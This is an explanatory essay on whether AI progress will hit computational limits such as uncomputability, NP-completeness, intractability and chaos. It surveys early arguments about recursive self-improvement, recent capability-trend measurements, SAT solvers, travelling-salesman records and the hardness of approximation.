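# Whether AI progress will meet unforeseen computational limits like NP-completeness and chaos

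## What a computational limit on AI would be

Some results in computer science and physics show that certain tasks are impossible for any machine, or for any machine of practical size. In the early 1970s, computer scientists found that thousands of everyday problems, from scheduling to route planning, probably have no fast, exact method of solution (the theory of NP-completeness). About a decade earlier, meteorologists had found that some systems follow exact laws but still can't be forecast far ahead (chaos). Researchers in both fields were surprised by these limits. The question is whether AI, as it grows more capable, will run into these limits or similar ones that nobody has yet described.

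People who ask whether AI will meet a computational limit mostly want to know whether the limit would stop AI near the human level, or only so far above that level as to make little practical difference. The answer depends on the kind of limit.

### Running time and input size

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a machine can follow without judgment to turn an input into an answer. A problem, in the technical sense, is a general question, such as whether any given list of parcels can be split between two trucks so that the loads weigh exactly the same. An instance is one particular input, such as a list of fifty parcels and their weights. The input size, n, measures how big the instance is, which here is the number of parcels. The running time is the number of elementary steps an algorithm takes, as a function of n.

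The growth of that function matters far more than its value at any one size. Suppose a clerk wants to find two parcels with the same address. Comparing every parcel with every other takes roughly n² steps. To balance the trucks, the crudest method tries every possible loading, and since each parcel can go on either truck there are 2ⁿ of them. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second:

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
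|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 300 | 90,000 | 90 microseconds | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Faster hardware hardly helps the second method. On a machine a thousand times faster, the first method can handle about 32 times as many parcels in a day, while the second can handle only about ten more. Computer scientists' formal stand-in for "fast" is polynomial time, which means that the running time grows at most as a fixed power of n.

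The table describes just two algorithms, but a problem is hard only if every algorithm for it is slow, including those nobody has invented yet. If each parcel weighs a whole number of grams, a textbook method can find an even split of three hundred parcels, or show that none exists, in well under a second. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, as the essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, so a program that runs a thousand times faster on every input counts as no better. Many of the theory's results concern the worst instance of each size, which may be nothing like the instances people meet in practice. The theory also doesn't account for how much a solution is worth to the people who want it.

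Chaos is a property of some dynamical systems. A dynamical system consists of a state, which is a set of numbers describing the system at one moment, and a rule that gives the next state from the present one. A swinging pendulum's state is its angle and speed. The atmosphere's state is the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at every point. To forecast, one measures the state and applies the rule repeatedly. The right rule and an exact measurement would give a correct forecast, but no measurement is exact, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless. The arithmetic may take little computing time, but the forecaster still lacks information about the starting state, which a faster computer does not supply.

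### Four kinds of limit

Some problems are uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops or runs forever. If such a decider existed, someone could write a new program that runs the decider on the new program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "runs forever". Either output would be wrong, so the decider cannot exist. An AI that runs on a computer therefore cannot solve this problem either, however intelligent it is and however much computing power it has.

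A problem is intractable when algorithms for it exist but all of them are too slow on instances of useful size. Perfect play in chess, generalised to a board of n by n squares, has been proved intractable because the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. NP-complete problems are widely and strongly suspected to be intractable, but this has not been proved.

Unpredictability comes from missing information. The forecaster knows the rule the system follows and has enough computing power to apply it, but would need more precise measurements than any instrument can make.

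Finally, matter, energy or money can run out. Shortages of chips, electricity, training data or willing investors may well slow AI in the coming years, but these are questions of supply and fall outside the subject. The boundary with intractability is not sharp, since "too slow" always means too slow for some budget. A workable test is to see how much doubling the budget helps. Doubling it goes a long way towards fixing a shortage of chips, but lets the 2ⁿ method load only one more parcel.

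### A ceiling or a slower climb

A limit on AI could be a ceiling, which capability never passes whatever the resources, or a slowdown, in which every further step is possible but takes more resources than the last. People who speak of AI "hitting a limit" often don't say which they mean. Uncomputability puts a ceiling on what anyone can do with a problem. Intractability mostly produces a slowdown, because more resources always allow a little more progress.

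*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, estimates that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the result down from 11.25. Suppose, generously, that the computing power available for loading parcels grew as quickly. The 2ⁿ method could then handle about 3.3 more parcels each year, while the n² method could handle more than three times as many as the year before. Neither method has a maximum number of parcels, but progress would seem to have nearly stopped to anyone relying on the 2ⁿ method.

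It is an open question how the capability of AI as a whole grows with compute. If each equal gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, then exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in capability. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can give a definitive answer. They expect growth that feeds on itself to level off into an S-curve eventually, as it typically does in finite systems, but they say it is unknown when that would happen for AI that automates AI research.

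Finding a real limit might also reveal little about how machines compare with people. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in a passage Gwern quotes, notes that if the hard search problems of computer science have no fast algorithm, this plausibly limits human brains as much as electronic computers.

### Early forms of the worry

The early arguments were mostly about limits that would slow AI down. In August 2005, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI, discussed the question under the subject line "Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI" (unfriendly AI). Phil Goetz had proposed that more intelligent thinking comes from adding layers of abstraction or more knowledge, and that the computation needed for reasoning then grows exponentially with the number of things reasoned about. He concluded that an AI with a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power could not outthink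 us, or could do so only very slowly. Chris Paget objected that this assumes the brain already uses more than 1% of its theoretical power. Mikko Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI*, replied that the conclusion depends on whether the problems the AI needs to solve are tractable. If they have fast and good approximate solutions, limiting the AI's computing power achieves little.

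Särelä then turned to a popular argument for explosive growth, in which an AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and so designs the next generation in half the time. If the first design takes a year and doubles the speed, and later designs are no harder, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to two years, so infinitely many generations would be finished by then. But if each design takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed, every generation takes a year, and growth is only exponential. If the work triples each time, each generation takes 1.5 times as long as the last. Särelä believed the difficulty rises, because chip makers had kept capacity doubling every two years only by using exponentially more computer time and brainpower on each generation.

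The technology writer Ramez Naam later applied the same reasoning to intelligence, in two posts that Gwern reproduces. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind of level √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% of its own. Naam reported that almost any non-linear difficulty made the growth converge in this model, which left out new hardware arriving over time. The former Microsoft technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued more loosely that people will never lack work because some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers. Gwern replies that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same way, yet machines mastered them.

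None of these writers had measurements of how the difficulty of improving AI scales. Naam's square law and the linear law he was arguing against were both suppositions.

### How fast capability is growing

So far the main measured trends do not show a slowdown. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. The top score rose from 136.6 in that month to 162.5 in June 2026. Globaia explains that the scale arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time,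 at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months over 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The best models have meanwhile become too capable for METR's original tasks to measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

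The two charts cover much the same models and years, but one shows a straight line and the other an exponential, so whether growth is exponential depends partly on the unit. The units are also unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons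 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Results on messier work are weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) reports data from inside OpenAI and Google, where horizons on real research tasks were far shorter than the charts imply. At OpenAI, they also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

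This is not a computational limit. People do these tasks in hours or days, with brains that run on about twenty watts, so no theorem can make them impossible for a machine. A more likely cause is how the models are trained. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

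### Why an unforeseen limit is hard to test for

Limits also differ in how well established they are. Turing's result is a theorem, so it is settled. The hardness of NP-complete problems is a conjecture and could turn out to be false. Genewein and colleagues' list of what AI systems produced in 2026 includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow the algorithms for one such problem must be. A limit that nobody has thought of can't be proved or refuted, because nobody has stated it. Someone who believes in such a limit can always place it a little beyond what AI can currently do, so steady progress up to today does not contradict the belief.

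The growth curves would also give little warning of a limit. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its data because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the measurements produce very different ceilings. A standard (logistic) S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling lies only a tenth below the pure exponential, which is hard to see in data whose confidence intervals METR called "still very wide". If the early doubling time is four months, the same curve reaches half its ceiling about thirteen months later. A ceiling not far above today's systems could therefore become obvious by the end of next year even though the data don't show it now.

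METR looked directly for obstacles to AI progress inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigators estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would become a serious bottleneck over the following twelve months. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the investigators said they had no confidence in this last conclusion, and their understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times while they worked. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

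## NP-completeness and exact solutions

A finished plan for the truck-loading problem is easy to check, because a clerk only has to add up two columns of weights and compare them. Finding such a plan seems hard and may take a very long search. The problem is one of thousands that are NP-complete, and a fast exact algorithm for any one of them would give a fast exact algorithm for all.

### P and NP

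The theory of NP-completeness deals with yes-or-no questions. Finding the shortest route becomes one if we add a target, as in "is there a route shorter than 500 kilometres?" Asking a few dozen such questions with different targets is enough to find the shortest length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as checking whether two parcels on a list share an address.

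NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time when given a certificate, which is a reasonably short piece of evidence such as the loading plan for the trucks. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an imaginary machine that always guesses the right certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer.

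The definition requires a short proof only when the answer is yes. One plan is enough to prove that an even split exists, but a clerk who claims that there is none usually has no comparably short proof.

### Turning one problem into another

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, which converts the instance and solves the result. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

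The reduction from 3-SAT to Independent Set is short enough to work through. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, contains at most three options, and at least one of them must hold. The formula below uses the variables x, y and z and has three clauses, one per row.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
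| Clause 1 | x true | y true | z true |
| Clause 2 | x false | y true | z false |
| Clause 3 | x false | y false | z true |

Independent Set asks whether a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, contains k points with no line between any two. Here the graph has one point for each of the nine entries. A line joins every two points in the same row, which gives three triangles. Within each column, a line joins every "true" to every "false", which adds two lines per column and brings the total to 15. k is 3, the number of clauses.

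If some choice of values satisfies the formula, every row has an entry that holds. Picking one such entry from each row gives three points with no line between any two of them, because they are in different rows and x can't be both true and false. Conversely, any three points with no line between them give values that satisfy the formula. Each triangle can contain only one of the points, so every row has one, and the column lines ensure that the points don't contradict each other. In this example, the points could be "y true" from the first two rows and "z true" from the third, and x can take either value.

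The same method works for any number of clauses. With m clauses, the graph has at most 3m points and there are about 4.5m² pairs to check, so the work is polynomial in m. A fast algorithm for Independent Set would therefore also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

### The first NP-complete problems

A reduction only passes hardness from one problem to another, so someone had to prove directly that a first problem was NP-complete. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Stephen Cook, 1971) did this for satisfiability, the version of 3-SAT with clauses of any length. The proof starts from an arbitrary problem in NP and the program that checks its certificates. It introduces a variable for every elementary fact about a run of that program, such as "at step 12, memory cell 5 holds a 1". The clauses require that the run start from the given input, that each step follow from the one before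 by the program's rules, and that the run end in "yes". Values that satisfy all the clauses describe a run in which some certificate passes the check, so the formula has a solution exactly when the answer to the original instance is yes. A run of T steps can reach at most T cells, so the number of variables grows roughly with T², which is still polynomial.

Cook also showed how to shorten the clauses. A new variable w splits "a or b or c or d" into two clauses, "a or b or w" and "not w or c or d". Either value of w satisfies only one of the new clauses, so at least one of the original four entries must be true to satisfy the other. Repeating this leaves only clauses of three entries, so 3-SAT is NP-complete too. Cook then extended the result to graphs, using the construction above but joining compatible entries instead of conflicting ones.

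Leonid Levin, a student in Moscow, reached much the same results independently. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, he explains that a problem can have an algorithm and still be impractical to solve, because the algorithm may require a "fantastically large amount of work". David Johnson's *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (2012) reports that Levin submitted this two-page paper in June 1972 and that it appeared the next year, with six NP-complete search problems and no proofs.

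Richard Karp's *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) showed how widely the idea applied. It listed 21 NP-complete problems, of which Johnson counts 19 as additions to Cook's. They included colouring a map-like graph with few colours, packing a knapsack, and finding a round trip through a network that visits every point once. In an introduction to a reprint of the paper, Karp (2010) recalled that most of the reductions were easy to find. This was surprising because researchers had spent years on these problems separately. Now a failure on any one of them counted as evidence about all the others.

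Karp could not classify three problems: linear programming, testing whether a number is prime, and deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling. Mathematicians later found polynomial-time algorithms for the first two, though they found the one for primes only in 2002. So people may still find a fast algorithm for a problem after decades of failed attempts, but nobody has yet found one for an NP-complete problem.

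### What follows if P differs from NP

If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, then no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem exactly in polynomial time. Every algorithm either fails on some instances or has a running time that outgrows every fixed power of n. Like Turing's theorem, this limit applies to AI as much as to any other software.

The result concerns how running time grows as n increases without limit, so it doesn't give a size at which instances become impractical to solve. A programmer could in principle solve any finite set of instances by storing their answers in a table. The result also doesn't establish how common hard instances are. An algorithm could be fast on all but one in a billion instances of each size without contradicting it.

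For example, truck loading is NP-complete, but a textbook method easily handles hundreds of real parcels. The method's running time grows with the total weight in grams, so it becomes impractical only when the weights run to dozens of digits, far heavier than any real parcel. Forcing anything close to the full 2³⁰⁰ steps on a list of three hundred parcels would require weights of about ninety digits.

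It also doesn't follow that the running time is exponential. Johnson points out that a running time such as n raised to the power log n is not polynomial, yet is far from what people usually mean by exponential. For n = 100, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which would take five and a half hours on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. The same machine would need 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats how quickly NP-complete problems can be solved as a separate question from P versus NP. The best-known conjecture about that question, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026.

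The existence of NP-complete problems does not prove that P differs from NP. Karp wrote in his abstract, reprinted on the blog Computational Complexity (2005), that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems will stay intractable. At the conference where Karp presented them, John Hopcroft remarked that, for all anyone knew, every problem in NP could be solved in time proportional to the input size n. He thought it reasonably safe to predict that nobody would prove within five years that any of these problems needs more than n² steps. Forty years later, Johnson had still seen no such proof.

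### Why a proof is so difficult

Mathematicians have proved that some problems, such as chess on an n-by-n board, take exponential time to solve. The proof for chess uses Turing's argument about the halting problem. Mathematicians construct a program that takes any program as input, runs that program on its own code for an exponentially long time, and then gives the opposite answer. No much faster program can give the same answers on every input, so the problem it solves takes exponential time, and a reduction shows that chess does too. Cook noted that satisfiability plays the same role within NP as the halting problem does among uncomputable problems, but that Turing's argument apparently could not be adapted to prove that satisfiability is hard.

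Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 why Turing's argument can't settle whether P equals NP. They considered what would happen if every program could use a magic box that instantly answers all questions of one particular kind. Turing's argument involves running programs without looking at how they work, so it still holds when they all have the box. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one box with which P equals NP (it is so powerful that certificates add nothing) and another with which the two differ. If an argument that ignores the box could settle the question for ordinary programs, it would give the same answer with either box, and for one of them that answer would be wrong. Computer scientists call this barrier relativization.

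Many researchers then turned to circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logic gates. Any polynomial-time algorithm yields a reasonably small circuit for each input size, so showing that some problem in NP has no small circuits would prove that P ≠ NP. The natural plan is to find a property that most functions have, that a program can test for fairly quickly, and that no function with a small circuit has. One would then show that satisfiability has this property.

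In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that this plan, which they called a natural proof, probably can't work. The plan needs an efficient test for a sign that most random functions have and functions with small circuits lack. Cryptographers believe they can build functions that have small circuits but look random to every efficient test. If they are right, no such sign exists, because testing for it would tell their functions apart from random ones. The kind of hardness that people want to prove would then rule out this way of proving it.

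Neither barrier shows that the question is unanswerable. A successful proof would have to use the internal workings of the programs it covers, and would need a sign of complexity that is either rare or very hard to test for. Cook wrote in 1971 that a proof would be a major breakthrough, and in November 2026 Brunner and colleagues still had to state P ≠ NP as an assumption.

### Exact answers in practice

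Programs called SAT solvers now decide satisfiability for formulas from chip design, software checking and scheduling. Gwern mentions planning problems that turn into formulas with millions of clauses and variables. A solver guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences. For instance, if all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the last one must be true. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination, which often rules out a vast number of other cases. Solvers that combined these steps efficiently appeared around 2000. On formulas from hardware checking with tens of thousands of variables, they were up to a hundred times faster than any earlier approach.

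Progress since then has come more from better algorithms than from better hardware, according to researchers who compared twenty-year-old solvers on new machines with new solvers on twenty-year-old machines. The annual SAT Competition typically allows 5,000 seconds per formula, and in the early 2020s the winners solved roughly 70% of the formulas, which the organisers had chosen to be challenging.

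Solvers have also settled open questions in mathematics. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to determine whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but impossible once 7,825 is included. There are 2 to the power 7,825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, but the solver ruled them all out in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

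The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of places. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, by the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues, quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is roughly how long it would take to check all 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours at a billion a second. But a method from 1962, which stores the best way to cover each subset of the cities and builds longer routes from shorter ones, needs only about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which at the same speed takes about two seconds for 22 cities.

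Larger instances need a different approach, such as the cutting-plane method. It first allows impossible tours, such as ones that count each of two roads as half used. The shortest tour under these loose rules is easy to compute, and no real tour can be shorter, because real tours are allowed too. The method then adds rules that exclude more and more of the impossible tours, which raises this lower bound. When adding rules stops helping, the program splits the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and continues with each half. Once the lower bound reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is optimal.

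The largest instance known to have been solved this way has 85,900 points and comes from a chip design at Bell Laboratories. The computation ran from February 2005 to April 2006 and used about 136 years of processor time, which made it hard for anyone else to repeat. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) therefore provides a certificate of optimality that a single processor could check in 569 hours, about 1/2,000 of the original processor time.

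For tours along real roads and footpaths, the record is the 81,998 South Korean bars. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares it with four earlier instances:

| Stops | Year | Subproblems searched | Processor years (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
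| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

The number of stops in a tour is a poor predictor of the processor time needed to solve it. The bar tour took less than a fifth of the processor time of the UK pub tour, although it has far more stops. This was partly because the team used a better method, spending much more effort on each subproblem in order to have fewer of them, but they wondered whether they had also been lucky with this map. A much smaller tour, of 383 Korean mountain peaks, took the team 0.88 seconds to solve on a desktop computer, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*.

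Finding the shortest tour of the bars was also much quicker than proving it was the shortest. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the data on 10 December 2024. Within an hour his search program had found a tour less than 0.1% longer than the optimum, and the next day it found one that was later proved optimal. Proving that no shorter tour exists took the rest of the three months. An AI that plans routes would have little use for that proof.

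### Where the hard instances are

In the mid-1970s, Karp tried to explain why simple methods do so well on NP-hard problems by studying how they perform on random instances. He describes the work as technically successful but not very influential, because nobody could show that the random instances resembled those that arise in practice. In 2010 he still called the success of many such methods a mystery. The usual explanation is that formulas from industry have a hidden structure. For example, a chip consists of modules with few connections between them, so a contradiction in one part often doesn't involve the rest. Researchers have found measures of structure that correlate with solving time, but they have no full theory of which formulas will be easy to solve.

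Random formulas have no such structure. Each clause contains three of the n variables, chosen at random, and a coin flip for each determines whether it is negated. The difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. With few clauses there are many solutions, and almost any sensible search will find one. With very many, contradictions show up early. The hard formulas are concentrated between these extremes. As n grows, the change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable becomes sharper, and experiments put it at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

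A short calculation shows why such a change must occur. A random clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so any given assignment survives it with probability 7/8. With r clauses per variable, the average number of surviving assignments is (2 × (7/8)ʳ)ⁿ. Once r exceeds 5.19, the expression in the outer brackets falls below 1 and a large formula almost certainly has no solution. The true threshold is lower because solutions come in clusters, so a few formulas have very many and raise the average. By 2009 mathematicians had proved only that any threshold must lie between 3.52 and 4.49.

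In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that the running time of a standard solver peaks near this threshold. The formulas there have few solutions or none, and the solver detects a wrong guess only after a long search. A random formula near the threshold with several hundred variables can take an exact solver longer than an industrial formula with a million. Researchers have since used such random formulas to test language models as well. Even near the threshold, the difficulty depends on the method. In the early 2000s physicists adapted techniques from the study of disordered magnets and found solutions for random formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, just below the threshold, but their method can't prove that a formula has no solution.

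Some formulas are hard for SAT solvers even though people can easily see that they can't be satisfied. One family states that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes with no two in the same hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any refutation by resolution, the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, grows exponentially with n. The theorem applies only to resolution, so an AI that can switch to another method, such as counting the pigeons and holes, gets around it.

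### Average-case hardness and cryptography

A problem is hard on average, for a given way of drawing random instances, if no polynomial-time algorithm solves more than a small fraction of them. Cryptography depends on this property, which is stronger than worst-case hardness. A cipher is useless if an attacker can quickly break it for all but one key in a billion, even if the remaining keys make it hard to break in the worst case.

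Cryptographers need a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all random inputs. Levin's *Hardness of Search Problems* (Boston University) gives multiplication as an example of an easy function whose reversal seems hard. A computer multiplies two 125-digit primes in well under a millisecond, but researchers who recovered two such primes from their 250-digit product in 2020 used about 2,700 years of processor time. Computational hardness should therefore constrain a capable AI most directly in cryptography, because whoever sets the problem can choose hard instances.

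That hardness is less certain than the hardness of 3-SAT. If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist, but nobody has proved that they exist if P differs from NP. Most experts also doubt that factoring is NP-complete. Levin found a counterpart to NP-completeness for random instances. He showed that if a certain tiling problem, with tiles drawn from a natural distribution, has an algorithm that is fast on average, then so does every problem in NP under any reasonable distribution.

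John Nash, the mathematician later famous for game theory, had anticipated much of this in 1955. In letters to the US National Security Agency, he conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work needed to find the key grows exponentially with the key's length. Johnson observes that this would imply more than just that P differs from NP. Nash did not expect anyone to prove his conjecture. He also proposed his own cipher, which the agency judged to offer only limited security. Researchers found it easy to break after the letters became public in 2012.

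## Approximate solutions and their limits

Keld Helsgaun's program found a nearly optimal tour of the Korean bars within an hour, which would be good enough for most people who plan routes. If P differs from NP, no fast algorithm always finds the exact optimum, but a fast algorithm might still always get close. This is possible for some NP-hard problems, but for others getting close is as hard as finding the optimum.

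### Approximation ratios

An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and comes with a proof that, on every instance, its answer is within a stated factor of the best possible one. This factor is called the approximation ratio. When the goal is to minimize a quantity, a ratio of 2 means the answer is at most twice the optimum, and when the goal is to maximize one, a ratio of 1/2 means the answer is at least half the optimum.

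The Vertex Cover problem is to find the smallest set of points in a graph that includes at least one end of every line. For example, a museum might want to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, with a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. A simple method is to pick any corridor with no guard at either end, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. The corridors picked this way share no junctions, so any plan needs a separate guard for each of them. The method posts two for each, so it uses at most twice the minimum number of guards.

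The goal in Max-3-SAT is to assign each variable true or false so as to satisfy as many clauses as possible. If each clause has three different variables and a coin flip sets each variable, a clause fails only when all three of its entries come out wrong. This happens one time in eight, so the coin flips satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. An algorithm can reach that average without randomness by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing a value that doesn't lower the expected number of satisfied clauses.

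### From any accuracy to almost none

Reductions preserve exact answers but often not approximate ones. The points outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, so finding the smallest cover also finds the largest independent set. But if the smallest cover of a 100-point graph has 50 points, the factor-2 method may return all 100, leaving an independent set of size zero when the largest has 50. Problems that are equally hard to solve exactly can therefore differ enormously in how hard they are to approximate.

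| Problem | Best known guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any fixed accuracy | only the exact optimum |
| Metric travelling salesman | slightly under 3/2 | below 111/110 |
| Vertex Cover | 2 | below √2, about 1.41 |
| Max-3-SAT | 7/8 | above 7/8 |
| Set Cover with n elements | about ln n | 0.99 ln n |
| Maximum Clique with n points | roughly n/(log n)³ | n to the power 0.99 |

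The knapsack problem asks for the most valuable selection of items under a weight limit. As with truck loading, there is an exact method whose running time grows with the size of the numbers, so making the numbers smaller speeds it up. With 100 items and a target accuracy of 1%, the unit of value can be 1/10,000 of the most valuable item's value, with every value rounded down to a whole number of units. Each item loses less than one unit, so the whole selection loses less than 100 units, which is 1% of the most valuable item's value and at most 1% of the optimum. The values now add up to at most a million units, and the exact method needs about 100 million steps.

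In the metric travelling-salesman problem, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In the 1970s, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a method whose tours are at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest one. Nobody improved on this ratio for general metric distances until 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by about 10⁻³⁶. Without the metric condition, no useful guarantee is possible unless P equals NP. Any graph can be turned into a travelling-salesman problem by giving its lines length 1 and every other pair of points an enormous length. An algorithm with a guaranteed ratio would then reveal whether the graph has a round trip through all its points, and deciding that is one of Karp's NP-complete problems.

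An example of the Set Cover problem is finding the fewest teams that together have n required skills. The greedy method always adds the team that has the most of the missing skills. If k teams are enough, some team has at least 1/k of the missing skills, so each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of them. After about k ln n rounds, less than one skill is missing, which means none. For a thousand skills, the method may therefore hire up to about seven times as many teams as necessary. Irit Dinur and David Steurer completed a proof in 2014 that improving this guarantee by any constant factor is NP-hard.

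The Maximum Clique problem is to find the largest clique, meaning a group who all know one another, among n people. A single person counts as a clique, so it is trivial to find one within a factor of n of the largest. Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a clique of n^0.99 people from networks whose largest clique has only n^0.01.

### Why approximation can be hard

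Cook's reduction can't prove results like these. If a program's run goes wrong at a single step, the values describing it may satisfy every clause but one. An approximation algorithm could then satisfy 99.9999% of the clauses without revealing whether a correct run exists. Proving that approximation is hard requires a reduction with a gap, in which some choice of values satisfies all the clauses when the original answer is yes, and every choice of values violates at least a fixed fraction of them when it is no.

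The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, supplies the gap. It states that anyone with a valid certificate for an NP problem can rewrite it, in polynomial time, so that a checker needs to read only a constant number of its bits, at random positions. The checker always accepts a correct certificate and rejects every supposed certificate for a false claim at least half the time. The rewriting resembles an error-correcting code, in which any single mistake affects a large part of the text.

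The checker can be converted into a 3-SAT formula by listing every random choice it could make. There are only polynomially many choices, and each gives a condition on a few bits, which a fixed number of clauses can express. If the claim is false, at least half of the conditions fail whatever the bits are, so a fixed fraction of the clauses fails too.

Håstad found the best possible gap in 1997. His checker reads three bits of a certificate and tests only whether the number of ones has the required parity, odd or even. A correct certificate almost always passes, while a certificate for a false claim passes barely more than half the time. Four of the eight possible combinations of three bits have the wrong parity, so the test can be written as four clauses, each forbidding one of those combinations. Bits that fail the test violate exactly one of the four clauses, so if half the tests fail,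 one clause in eight is violated. It is therefore NP-hard to tell formulas that are almost fully satisfiable from formulas in which at most slightly over 7/8 of the clauses can hold. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than setting the variables by coin flips.

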